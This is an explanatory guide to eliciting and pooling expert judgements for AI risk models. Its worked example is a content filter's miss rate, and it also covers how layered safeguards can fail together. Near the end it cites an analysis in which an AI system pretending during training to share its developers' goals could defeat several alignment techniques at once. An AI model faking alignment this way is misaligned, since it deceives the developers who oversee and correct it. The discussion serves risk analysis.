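The analyst should also leave out any test results that will later update the prior. Suppose the experts read that the filter missed 3 of 40 test requests, and one of them sensibly moves from Beta(2, 18) to Beta(5, 55). If the analyst then applies the same 40 tests, the result is Beta(8, 92), which counts each test twice. If the experts already know the results, the analyst can treat their distribution as the posterior for those tests and update it only with new tests.

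Before the real session, the analyst tries the questions on a few people and trains the experts. In the reference case, the training mainly explains the task, the process and the questions, with worked examples and practice. It should also cover a mistake that Bojke and colleagues highlight, in which experts report how much cases vary instead of how uncertain they are about the average. An expert who has seen the filter miss 2% of harmful requests in one week and 30% in another might give a range of 2–30%. If the question is about the average over a year, the right range may be much narrower.

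Telling people that most ranges are too narrow does little good. Training that explains the biases and teaches ways to counter them works better, though not always. One such course made petroleum engineering students less overconfident but did not reduce their anchoring. There is stronger evidence for giving people repeated feedback on their own answers. A trainer could ask for 90% ranges for ten quantities with known answers, such as the miss rates of older filters. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about nine of the ten answers, and five or fewer only about once in 600 attempts. Someone whose ranges contain only five therefore has good reason to widen them. Analysts can also use questions like these to score experts, as the next section explains.

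### Three ways to ask

The quartile method, also called bisection, divides the expert's belief into four equally likely parts. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, explains it using bets. For the filter, with answers as misses per 1,000 harmful requests, the interview could go like this:

1. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, say 10 and 300.
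2. The expert picks the median, a number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below: 90.
3. The analyst asks the expert to suppose that the truth is below 90, and to split that range at a point where they would as happily bet £10 on the lower part as on the upper: 50.
4. The expert splits the range above 90 in the same way: 140.
5. The analyst checks that the expert finds all four parts equally likely, and that the truth is as likely to lie between 50 and 140 as outside that range.

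The method relies on medians because people judge them fairly well. In experiments that Dstl reviews, people who looked at samples of data estimated proportions and medians accurately, but they did worse with the means of lopsided samples and had trouble with variances and extreme values. These people could see the data, whereas an expert judging a filter has to work from memory.

Dstl suggests asking experts for the "most likely" value instead of the median to avoid confusing them, but that would cause a mistake here. If an expert's belief about the filter's miss probability is Beta(2, 18), the most likely value is 5.6% but the median is 8.7%. An analyst who treated 5.6% as the median would make the filter look better than the expert thinks it is.

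In the roulette method, or "chips and bins", the analyst divides the possible values into intervals (bins), and the expert spreads a fixed number of chips over them. With 20 chips, each stands for a 5% probability. An expert with roughly the same belief might put five chips on miss probabilities of 0–5%, seven on 5–10%, four on 10–15%, two on 15–20%, and one each on 20–25% and 25–30%. The expert can see the shape of the distribution and move chips to adjust it, but can't use 20 chips to express a 1% chance that the filter fails almost completely. The layout of the bins may also affect the answer, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see, as Falconer and colleagues note.

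In the four-step question, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Kuhnert and colleagues report that seven experts answered it to estimate the proportion of India's mango orchards that had seed weevils. For the filter, an expert might give a lowest value of 3%, a highest of 20%, a best estimate of 9%, and 80% confidence in the range.

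Experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts their ranges to a common level. A simple way is to stretch each range in proportion. If another expert gives 5% to 15%, with a best estimate of 9% and 60% confidence, an 80% range extends 80/60 times as far from the best estimate on each side, from 3.7% to 17%. This is an approximation, and if the expert had been 30% confident, it would have put the lower limit below zero. Fitting a beta distribution to the answers avoids that problem.

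### How the methods compare

Trials of these methods are rare. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, explain that a realistic trial needs highly qualified people to do complex work with unfamiliar tools, and needs many of them because individuals differ so much. A more basic difficulty is that when an expert's range misses the true value, the researcher can't tell whether the expert held a mistaken belief or expressed a reasonable one badly.

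Bojke and colleagues got around this by controlling what their participants knew. In a game, 72 students, mostly undergraduates, played doctors who chose between two pills each day and saw how many of 6 to 13 simulated patients recovered. The students then gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients that the better pill would help. Each student did this four times, twice with quartiles and twice with chips, which produced 288 distributions. Because the students knew only what the game had shown them, the researchers could calculate the distribution each student should have given.

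Neither method pushed the estimates up or down overall, but the distributions were often much too wide or too narrow. When the students saw 25 days of fairly steady results, their distributions were typically about four times as wide as they should have been, but when they saw 10 days on which the recovery rate varied a lot, their distributions were about half the correct width. Quartiles gave wider distributions than chips with the steady results, where the distributions were already too wide, and the two methods did about equally well with the variable results.

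So the students didn't adjust their uncertainty enough to the strength of the evidence. A filter whose miss rate jumps whenever attackers share a new trick resembles the second version of the game, so overconfidence is probably the greater danger when experts judge such a filter. But the experiment tested how students express what they have just seen, and an expert with years of mixed experience could do better or worse.

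The students preferred chips to quartiles. 43% rated chips easy, compared with 24% for quartiles, and 65% would choose chips in future, compared with 32% for quartiles. This is a good reason to offer chips to experts who seldom use statistics. If the risk depends on an unlikely but severe failure, quartiles may be the better choice because chips are coarse.

A second experiment asked the same students to judge a population that differed from the one they had seen. For instance, some had seen patients from two groups in a ratio of about 80 to 20 and had to predict the result for an even split. Their answers were about as accurate as those about the original mix. Testers of the filter face a similar task. If 80% of their requests are in English, they will see a miss rate of about 8%, which they have to adjust to 10% because only two thirds of real users' requests are in English. The students'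 accuracy is encouraging, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in accuracy between the two tasks. The students had also seen how both groups responded, so the experiment tells us little about adjusting for a kind of attacker the expert has never met.

The evidence for the four-step question comes from trials that Bojke and colleagues review. Soll and Klayman found that students were less overconfident when they gave a lowest, a highest and a median value separately than when they gave an 80% range in one step. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues then found that epidemiologists and ecologists gave even wider ranges when they also stated their confidence and could revise their answers. One explanation is that people are better at evaluating a range than at producing one. These trials compared the four-step question with simpler ways of asking for a range, so they don't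 show that it is more accurate than quartiles or chips.

All three methods can begin with the outer limits, which may keep the expert from anchoring on a central value, and they all let the expert revise answers. The expert's workload depends more on the number of questions than on the method. The quartile method takes five numbers for each quantity, so each expert who judges the filter under ten sets of conditions has to supply 50 numbers. Falconer and colleagues list fatigue among the things that distort answers.

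### Fitting a curve and checking it with the expert

Three quartiles don't make a complete distribution, and the risk model needs one. The usual approach is to choose a family of curves, such as the beta, and find the member that comes closest to the answers. Least squares does this by minimising

[F(0.05) − 0.25]² + [F(0.09) − 0.50]² + [F(0.14) − 0.75]²

where F(q) is the probability that the curve assigns to miss probabilities below q. Among beta distributions with whole-number parameters, Beta(2, 18) gives the smallest total. It doesn't match the answers exactly, and it needn't, since the expert could easily have said 8% or 10% instead of 9%.

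Other curves fit nearly as well. The table compares Beta(2, 18) with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 8.6%. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

| Miss probability | Expert's chance of a lower value | Beta(2, 18) | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| 9% | 50% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| 14% | 75% | 76.7% | 73.8% |

The two curves nearly match at the expert's three answers but differ in the upper tail. Beta(2, 18) puts a 5% chance on miss probabilities above 22.6%, while the lognormal puts a 5% chance on values above 30%. The mean is 10% for the beta and 11.5% for the lognormal, so if the reviewers miss 20%, the forecast is 10 harms a year with the beta and 11.5 with the lognormal. Nothing the expert has said so far settles which curve is right.

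The analyst therefore shows the expert the curve and asks about its tails. Dstl recommends using the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are 0.019 and 0.226 for Beta(2, 18). The question might be:

> The curve fitted to your answers gives a 1 in 20 chance that the filter would miss fewer than 19 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would miss more than 226. How could each of those happen? Does either chance seem too high or too low to you?

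Asking how each could happen encourages the expert to think beyond the most obvious cases. In another study that Bojke and colleagues review, environmental science students became less overconfident about sea-level rise when they had to think of reasons their limits might be wrong and consider betting on their ranges.

Feedback can also expose a misunderstanding. Kuhnert and colleagues describe a fish biologist whose answers about longtail tuna implied 138 fish per square kilometre, which was plainly unrealistic. When the analysts showed the biologist a graph of what the answers implied, they learned that the answers rested largely on Taiwanese catch records. The revised answers implied 1.8 fish per square kilometre. The analysts noticed this error because the first estimate was so unrealistic, but an estimate that a filter misses 4% of cases would look plausible even if the true rate were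 12%. Analysts should therefore ask for the expert's reasons even when the curve looks sensible.

Sometimes the expert rejects a tail for a specific reason. Suppose the expert sees a 5% chance that someone will publish a trick that gets 60% of harmful requests past the filter, and thinks Beta(2, 18) is right otherwise. The analyst can keep the beta curve with a weight of 95% and give the 60% miss rate a weight of 5%, since stretching the curve to cover the trick would distort the rest of the expert's belief. The mean miss rate rises to 12.5%, and the forecast rises to 12.5 harms a year if the reviewers still miss 20%.

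In our example the expert thinks about both tails, finds them reasonable and accepts Beta(2, 18). The analyst stores the expert's original answers and reasons alongside the curve.

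## Combining the judgements of several experts

A risk model needs one distribution for the filter's miss probability, but a panel supplies several. Suppose the panel has three experts. (A real panel should have at least five, but three keep the arithmetic short.) A benchmark tester, who ran the supplier's standard tests, gives a best estimate of 0.02. The abuse investigator who accepted Beta(2, 18) as a description of their belief gives 0.10. A red-teamer, whose job is to attack the company's own filter, gives 0.40. If the reviewers miss 20% of what reaches them, the three estimates imply 2, 10 and 40 harms a year.

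An analyst can have the experts discuss the question until they agree on one distribution, or can pool their separate answers, which means combining them with a formula. Many procedures use a mix of discussion and pooling.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The table compares three common group procedures. SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate.

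| Stage | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone | Each expert privately writes down quantiles | Each expert researches the question and answers alone |
| Feedback | A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary | The facilitator shows the group everyone's distribution | The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers |
| Discussion | None directly between experts | In a meeting led by the facilitator | In a meeting, by email or on a website, with a facilitator |
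| Later answers | Experts revise anonymously, for one or more rounds | The group agrees on one distribution | Each expert revises once, in private |
| Result | Usually a median or average of the last round | The agreed distribution | A formula applied to the revised answers |

All three start with private answers because group discussion can go wrong in two ways. One is dominance, when a senior or forceful person has more influence than their evidence deserves. The other is false consensus, when people go along with an answer they don't believe, which makes the group look more certain than it is.

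Delphi prevents dominance by hiding who gave which answer. It does less to prevent false consensus, because experts can still see what most of the others answered. In the ransomware study described earlier, a panellist that had read the question correctly halved its estimate after learning that it was far above the rest. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that real improvement between rounds seems to require feedback that includes the experts' reasons. Misunderstandings are also harder to clear up when experts can't talk to each other. If the red-teamer sees only that two colleagues gave much lower numbers, they may not realise that those colleagues were picturing different users.

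In SHELF, the experts don't have to agree. After the discussion, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it all. The red-teamer can still think the miss rate is high while accepting that an outsider would give that view only some weight. It is mostly up to the facilitator to stop anyone from dominating, by drawing out quiet members and having the people with the most extreme estimates explain them first. The result therefore depends on how well the facilitator does this, and a second meeting of the same people might produce a different distribution. Hanea and colleagues object to seeking consensus by discussion because others can't verify or reproduce the result, and because groups are prone to overconfidence and groupthink.

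IDEA keeps the discussion but doesn't seek agreement. Experts may reveal which first estimate was theirs by defending it, but they give their second estimate privately, so nobody has to give in publicly or save face. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose IDEA for the models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They spread the two rounds over a longer period to limit fatigue, and brought in forecasters with strong records to question the specialists' reasoning.

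Some evidence that discussion helps comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 people using IDEA answered questions about world events, typically in groups of ten. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants who changed their forecasts moved towards what actually happened. However, no control group answered twice without a discussion, so the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Participants who posted more comments were also more accurate, but they may already have known more.

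The participants' ranges also narrowed after discussion. Narrower ranges did not reliably go with better accuracy in this tournament, so the narrowing isn't evidence that they knew more. If a panel becomes much more confident during a discussion, the analyst should ask what new fact justified the change.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

If the experts still disagree, the simplest formula is the average of their probabilities:

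q = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)/n

For the three estimates this is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40)/3 = 0.173.

Another common formula is the geometric average of the odds. The odds of a miss are the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a catch. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

q/(1 − q) = [q₁/(1 − q₁) × q₂/(1 − q₂) × … × qₙ/(1 − qₙ)]^(1/n)

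The three experts put the probability that a harmful request gets past the filter at 2%, 10% and 40%, which are odds of 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667. The mean of the probabilities is 0.173, so 87 of the 500 harmful requests get past the filter each year. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.115, which converts to a probability of 0.115/1.115 = 0.103, or 51 requests a year. The same three answers therefore lead to a forecast of about 17 harms a year with the first method and about 10 with the second.

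The average of probabilities is the right formula if one of the experts is correct and the analyst has no idea which. The geometric average makes more sense if all three are estimating the same quantity, with errors that are as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. Analysts rarely know which is the case, so it helps to compare how the formulas handle an extreme answer. If the benchmark tester had said 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the average would barely change, from 0.173 to 0.167, but the geometric average would drop from 0.103 to 0.019. An answer of zero would make the geometric average zero, whatever the others answered. The average of probabilities reacts more to a single very high estimate, but for a safety control, erring high is usually less dangerous.

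The choice matters even more for whole distributions. Suppose the tester's belief is Beta(2, 98), the investigator's is Beta(2, 18) and the red-teamer's is Beta(8, 12), with means of 2%, 10% and 40%. Averaging the three curves gives a distribution with a mean of 17.3% and a 35% chance that the filter misses more than a fifth of harmful requests. The geometric version multiplies the curves, takes the cube root and rescales, which for beta distributions is the same as averaging the parameters. The result is Beta(4, 42.7), with a mean of 8.6% and only about a 1% chance of missing more than a fifth, because the tester's narrow distribution gives almost no weight to the high miss rates that the red-teamer considers likely.

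Averaging the experts' quantiles needs only a spreadsheet, but it can produce a narrow range that every expert considers very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) explain this problem in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions would keep both possibilities. Cooke (2016) checked 33 expert panels in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* and found that in 18 of them, the ranges from averaged quantiles were inaccurate enough to fail a standard statistical test.

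Averaging medians can also mislead. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians a lot. Cooke (2026) reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that so many of the errors in experts' single-number forecasts are extreme that their average may not converge. This is less of a problem for a miss probability, which can't exceed 1, than for a quantity like the cost of a cyberattack.

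### Cooke's classical model

These formulas treat all experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The analyst already knows the answers to these questions or will soon know them. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, and a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall into them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

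The calibration score measures how well the actual counts match. With M seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fall in interval i, and pᵢ the share that should. The analyst calculates

D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty interval contributes zero. D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck, and the analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Our three experts might do as follows on ten seed questions:

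| True answer falls | Expected | Investigator | Red-teamer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 5% and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Between the median and 95% | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | | 1.50 | 2.98 | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.014 |

For the investigator, the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.50. The tester's 90% ranges missed half of the true answers.

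Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. They give an example of two experts whose answers differ only in four medians. One expert gets those four medians exactly right but scores 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other, because the scoring rule counts an exact hit as falling below the median. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation with ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise using the score to separate acceptable from poor calibration, often with a threshold of 0.05, and not to rank experts who score above the threshold.

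An expert can get a decent calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true answers fall inside the 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is 0.55. The classical model therefore has an information score that rewards concentrated distributions. For one question it is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the width of interval i as a share of the whole range of possible answers. On a range from 0% to 100%, quantiles of 2%, 9% and 23% score 1.27, while quantiles of 1%, 20% and 60% score 0.42. The analyst averages this score over the seed questions.

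An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration usually dominates, because the best and worst calibration scores in a panel typically differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores differ much less. The cut-off is there so that, over many questions, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the solution of choosing the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best score.

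Suppose the three experts have equal information scores and the cut-off is 0.05. The tester gets no weight, the investigator gets 0.68/(0.68 + 0.39) = 64% and the red-teamer gets 36%. The pooled estimate is 0.21, so 105 harmful requests a year would pass the filter. Both unweighted formulas give lower estimates because they include the tester, who was the most optimistic of the three.

The investigator's weight is nearly twice the red-teamer's, although Hanea and Nane would not call the investigator better calibrated. One way to avoid this is to average only the best performers' estimates, with equal weights. Huang, Broomell and Golman say in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that this method has worked well in practice. Here it would give (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25.

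### Whether the weights help

A fair test of performance weights uses questions that did not help to set them. Cooke and colleagues did this with 49 professional studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pooled distributions on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, with a combined score (calibration times information) that was typically 63% higher.

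The gain from performance weights came from narrower distributions rather than better calibration. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Both are acceptable, so the weights made the distributions more informative with little loss of calibration. But the test uses the same combined score that the classical model is designed to maximise, and someone setting a safety margin may care more about calibration than narrowness. The gain also depended heavily on having one very good expert. Performance weights roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and raised it by about 20% otherwise.

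The weights can be very unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight different experts received weight at least once, depending on which three questions were left out. Seven of the eight each had all the weight for some sets of omitted questions and none for others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method in general, but not any particular set of weights.

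Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians did worst. Averaging their distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result made the typical error about 32% smaller, and using performance weights made it about 39% smaller. The paper reports these as 46% and 65% improvements because it divides the larger error by the smaller. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging distributions instead of medians, which requires no seed questions. The figure for performance weights may also be too high, since this comparison seems to use the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

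Other results are mostly favourable but weaker. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis in which performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies, but that analysis was also by Cooke and a co-author and included many of the same panels. In their own tournament data, performance weights improved accuracy slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement* (Hartley, 2020) tested a different approach, which corrects for experts' overconfidence and for similarities between them. Across more than 20 studies, this approach was better calibrated than performance weighting but gave wider distributions.

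Critics doubt that a handful of seed questions can measure expertise. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that one such critique, by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, did not use the extensive performance data publicly available. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful. A more specific criticism, the random expert hypothesis, holds that experts' scores differ only by chance. One person has a bad day or gets questions that don't suit them, and the ranking would be different on another day.

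Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested the random expert hypothesis, which holds that differences between experts' scores are only noise. They scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times, randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. If the hypothesis were true, a real panel should look like its scrambled versions. If a few experts gave most of the bad answers, the others would score well, and the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than in most scrambled versions. In 20 panels, the real average was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas noise alone would produce two or three such panels. Marti and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may hold for about a fifth of panels.

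This is strong evidence that experts' performance on seed questions differs by more than chance. It doesn't show that the differences last beyond the session, because someone who was tired all day or misunderstood the 5% quantile would also do badly throughout. Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions measure the differences too roughly to produce useful weights. The results on held-out questions are better evidence of whether equal weights are at least as good.

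It is unclear whether those results apply to a filter. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists several studies of interventions, such as surgical procedures, fire prevention and grants to enrol children in health insurance, but none of software that people are trying to defeat.

### Seed questions for a control

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question that matters, so the two should be as similar as possible. Hanea and Nane rate seed questions by how close they are to the subject and by whether the answer already exists. For the filter, examples might be:

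| Subject | Answer | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Not yet known | Misses per 1,000 harmful requests in next month's audit | Most desirable |
| Same | Known, but not to the experts | The previous version's miss rate in Spanish, from an unpublished test | Reasonably desirable |
| Related | Not yet known | Another company's miss rate in a forthcoming test | Reasonably desirable |
| Related | Known, but not to the experts | The miss rate of an old spam filter | Last resort |

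For human reviewers, the analyst can slip known harmful requests into the queue and ask the experts how many the reviewers will let through.

Seed questions should have the same form as the main questions and should require judgement, not memory. Early guidance was to use eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 if the session lasts a day or more and has no more than 35 main questions. The answers to the seed questions must not appear in the evidence pack, and anyone who helps write the questions can't be on the panel.

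The calibration score treats an expert's errors as independent, but an expert who overrates attackers will probably be too high on all of ten questions about the same filter. Asking about several filters, languages and kinds of attack reduces this problem. If a control seldom fails, experts may give 0 as their 5% quantile, which the classical model doesn't allow, so the analyst should ask about misses per 100,000 requests instead of per 100. An analyst who uses next month's audit to weight the experts shouldn't use it again to update the prior.

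If good seed questions are available, the analyst can reasonably weight the experts by their performance on them and show the equally weighted result alongside. Equal weights are easier to defend if the only seed questions the analyst can find are about old spam filters.

### When to leave the disagreement visible

Before pooling the experts' judgements, the analyst should find out why they disagree. If the experts understood the question differently, the analyst should reword it and ask again. If they disagree about a specific event, such as whether someone will publish a way to bypass the filter, the risk model can include that event as a separate branch.

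Pooling is most damaging when it hides a disagreement that affects the decision. Suppose the company will launch its service only if it expects fewer than 15 harms a year. Averaging the probabilities gives 17 and taking the geometric average of the odds gives 10, so the choice of formula would decide the launch. In that case, the analyst should report all three experts' forecasts, 2, 10 and 40 harms, and the reasons for each. If the limit were 50, all three forecasts would support a launch and pooling would not affect the decision.

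Testing the filter on 20 typical harmful requests may be more useful than any formula for combining the experts' judgements. The filter would miss about eight if the red-teamer is right, two if the investigator is right, and probably none if the tester is right.

Hanea and colleagues agree that the individual answers should remain available alongside any pooled result. But they argue that a decision often needs a single estimate, and that experts' past performance can help show when an unusual opinion deserves attention. An expert who thinks of a kind of attack that nobody else has considered may be the most valuable member of the panel.

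In our example, discussion resolves most of the disagreement. The tester had used blunt requests in English, and the red-teamer had used requests written to beat the filter, but the question is about the requests that real users send. When the experts answer again in private, the tester goes up to 0.08, the red-teamer comes down to 0.12 and the investigator stays at 0.10. The choice of formula now hardly matters, since the average is 0.100 and the geometric average of the odds gives 0.099. The panel agrees that an impartial observer would find Beta(2, 18) reasonable, and adopts it as the prior. The analyst also keeps the first answers, including the red-teamer's 0.40 and the reason for it.

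## Judging several controls that may fail together

The panel's prior, Beta(2, 18), describes only the filter, but the forecast also depends on the reviewers' miss rate. So far that rate has been 20% of the requests that got past the filter. Suppose instead that a second panel had judged the reviewers without hearing about the filter, and said they miss 20% of all harmful requests.

With only these two separate judgements, the forecast could be anywhere from 0 to 50 harms a year. The filter misses 50 of the 500 harmful requests a year. The reviewers would miss 100 of the 500, which could include all of the filter's 50 or none of them. Multiplying the 500 requests by 0.10 and 0.20 gives 10 harms a year, which is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that the reviewers do as well on the requests the filter missed as on any others. If they would miss half of the filter's 50, the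 service causes 25 harms a year.

An expert's errors can also be correlated. Someone who underestimates attackers will probably be too optimistic about both the filter and the reviewers. This would be a problem even if the controls themselves failed independently, and it requires asking the expert a different question.

### Requests that get past both controls

Failures are dependent when some requests are harder than others for both controls. For example, users might disguise a fifth of the harmful requests as fiction:

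| Kind of request | Requests a year | Filter misses | Reviewers would miss | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 100 | 40% | 60% | 24 |
| Plain | 400 | 2.5% | 10% | 1 |
| All | 500 | 10% | 20% | 25 |

Within each kind of request, the controls fail independently (100 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 24). The dependence comes entirely from mixing the two kinds. If f and r are the chances that the filter and the reviewers miss a particular request, then

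average of f × r = (average of f) × (average of r) + covariance of f and r

where the covariance measures how much f and r rise and fall together from one request to another. Here that is 0.05 = 0.02 + 0.03. The covariance would be negative if the reviewers were especially good at spotting disguised requests, and the service would then cause fewer than 10 harms. An analyst who knows about the disguises can give them their own branch in the event tree, but often nobody knows in advance what will defeat both controls.

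In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Supporters of the method assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

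Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because the students were told not to discuss the work and programs from different universities shared failures. Some mistakes were easy to make. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as the disguised requests are in our example. They cautioned that their result came from versions of one small program and did not show that extra versions are useless.

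In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, and changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate these joint failures. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of about three. A model that assumed independence would have predicted an average of about 0.3, a reduction by a factor of more than a thousand.

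AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a system pretending during training to share its developers' goals. They judged that five of the seven conditions could defeat reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They judged two other inexpensive techniques, one using an AI's ratings and one using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, to be vulnerable to the same five conditions and one more,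 so adding them would cover none of the first technique's weaknesses.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is based on reasoning about the techniques, not on tests of whether they fail together. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasions. The analysis is a good reason to ask about dependence, but it doesn't provide a number for a risk model.

### Beliefs that are wrong together

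*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines dependence as a property of a person's beliefs. Two unknown quantities are independent for an expert if learning about one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other. To see how dependence affects the forecast, suppose the expert thinks the filter is equally likely to miss 4% or 16%, and the reviewers are equally likely to miss 10% or 30%. The reviewers' miss rate again applies to requests that have already passed the filter, so the forecast already allows for shared failures.

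| Filter misses | Reviewers miss | Harms a year | Chance if beliefs are independent | Chance if beliefs are fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4% | 30% | 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 16% | 10% | 8 | 25% | 0% |
| 16% | 30% | 24 | 25% | 50% |
| | | Mean forecast | 10 | 13 |

Linking the beliefs makes both extremes more likely. If the company's limit is 15 harms a year, the chance of exceeding it doubles from 25% to 50%. The mean also rises, because two high miss rates multiplied together add more harm than two low ones take away. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the expert's mean miss rates, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations and ρ the correlation between them, then

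mean of q₁ × q₂ = μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

The last term is again a covariance, now taken across the values the expert considers possible instead of across requests. In the table σ₁ is 0.06 and σ₂ is 0.10, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a mean of 500 × (0.02 + 0.003) = 11.5 harms. The effect grows with the number of controls. With three controls, each equally likely to miss 4% or 16%, fully linked beliefs about double the mean probability that all three fail, compared with independent beliefs.

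More testing would remove this second effect, because an expert who knew both miss rates exactly would have no errors left to link, but the disguised requests would still get past both controls. Linked beliefs also help, because the expert can learn something about the reviewers from a test of the filter.

### Asking about shared failures

The most direct question is the conditional one used earlier: of 1,000 harmful requests that get past the filter, how many would the reviewers let through? The analyst can multiply that fraction by the filter's miss rate to get the share of harmful requests that get past both, whatever the reason their failures are related. Experts may answer the question backwards, a mistake Werner and colleagues call confusion of the inverse. In the example with disguised requests, the reviewers miss 50% of what the filter misses, but the filter misses only 25% of what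 the reviewers would miss.

For a third control, experts would have to estimate how often it misses requests that got past the first two, and few experts will have seen such requests. A Bayesian network, a diagram that records how each event's probability depends on other events, can include these estimates. But Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated figures are hard to get from experts, and that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent.

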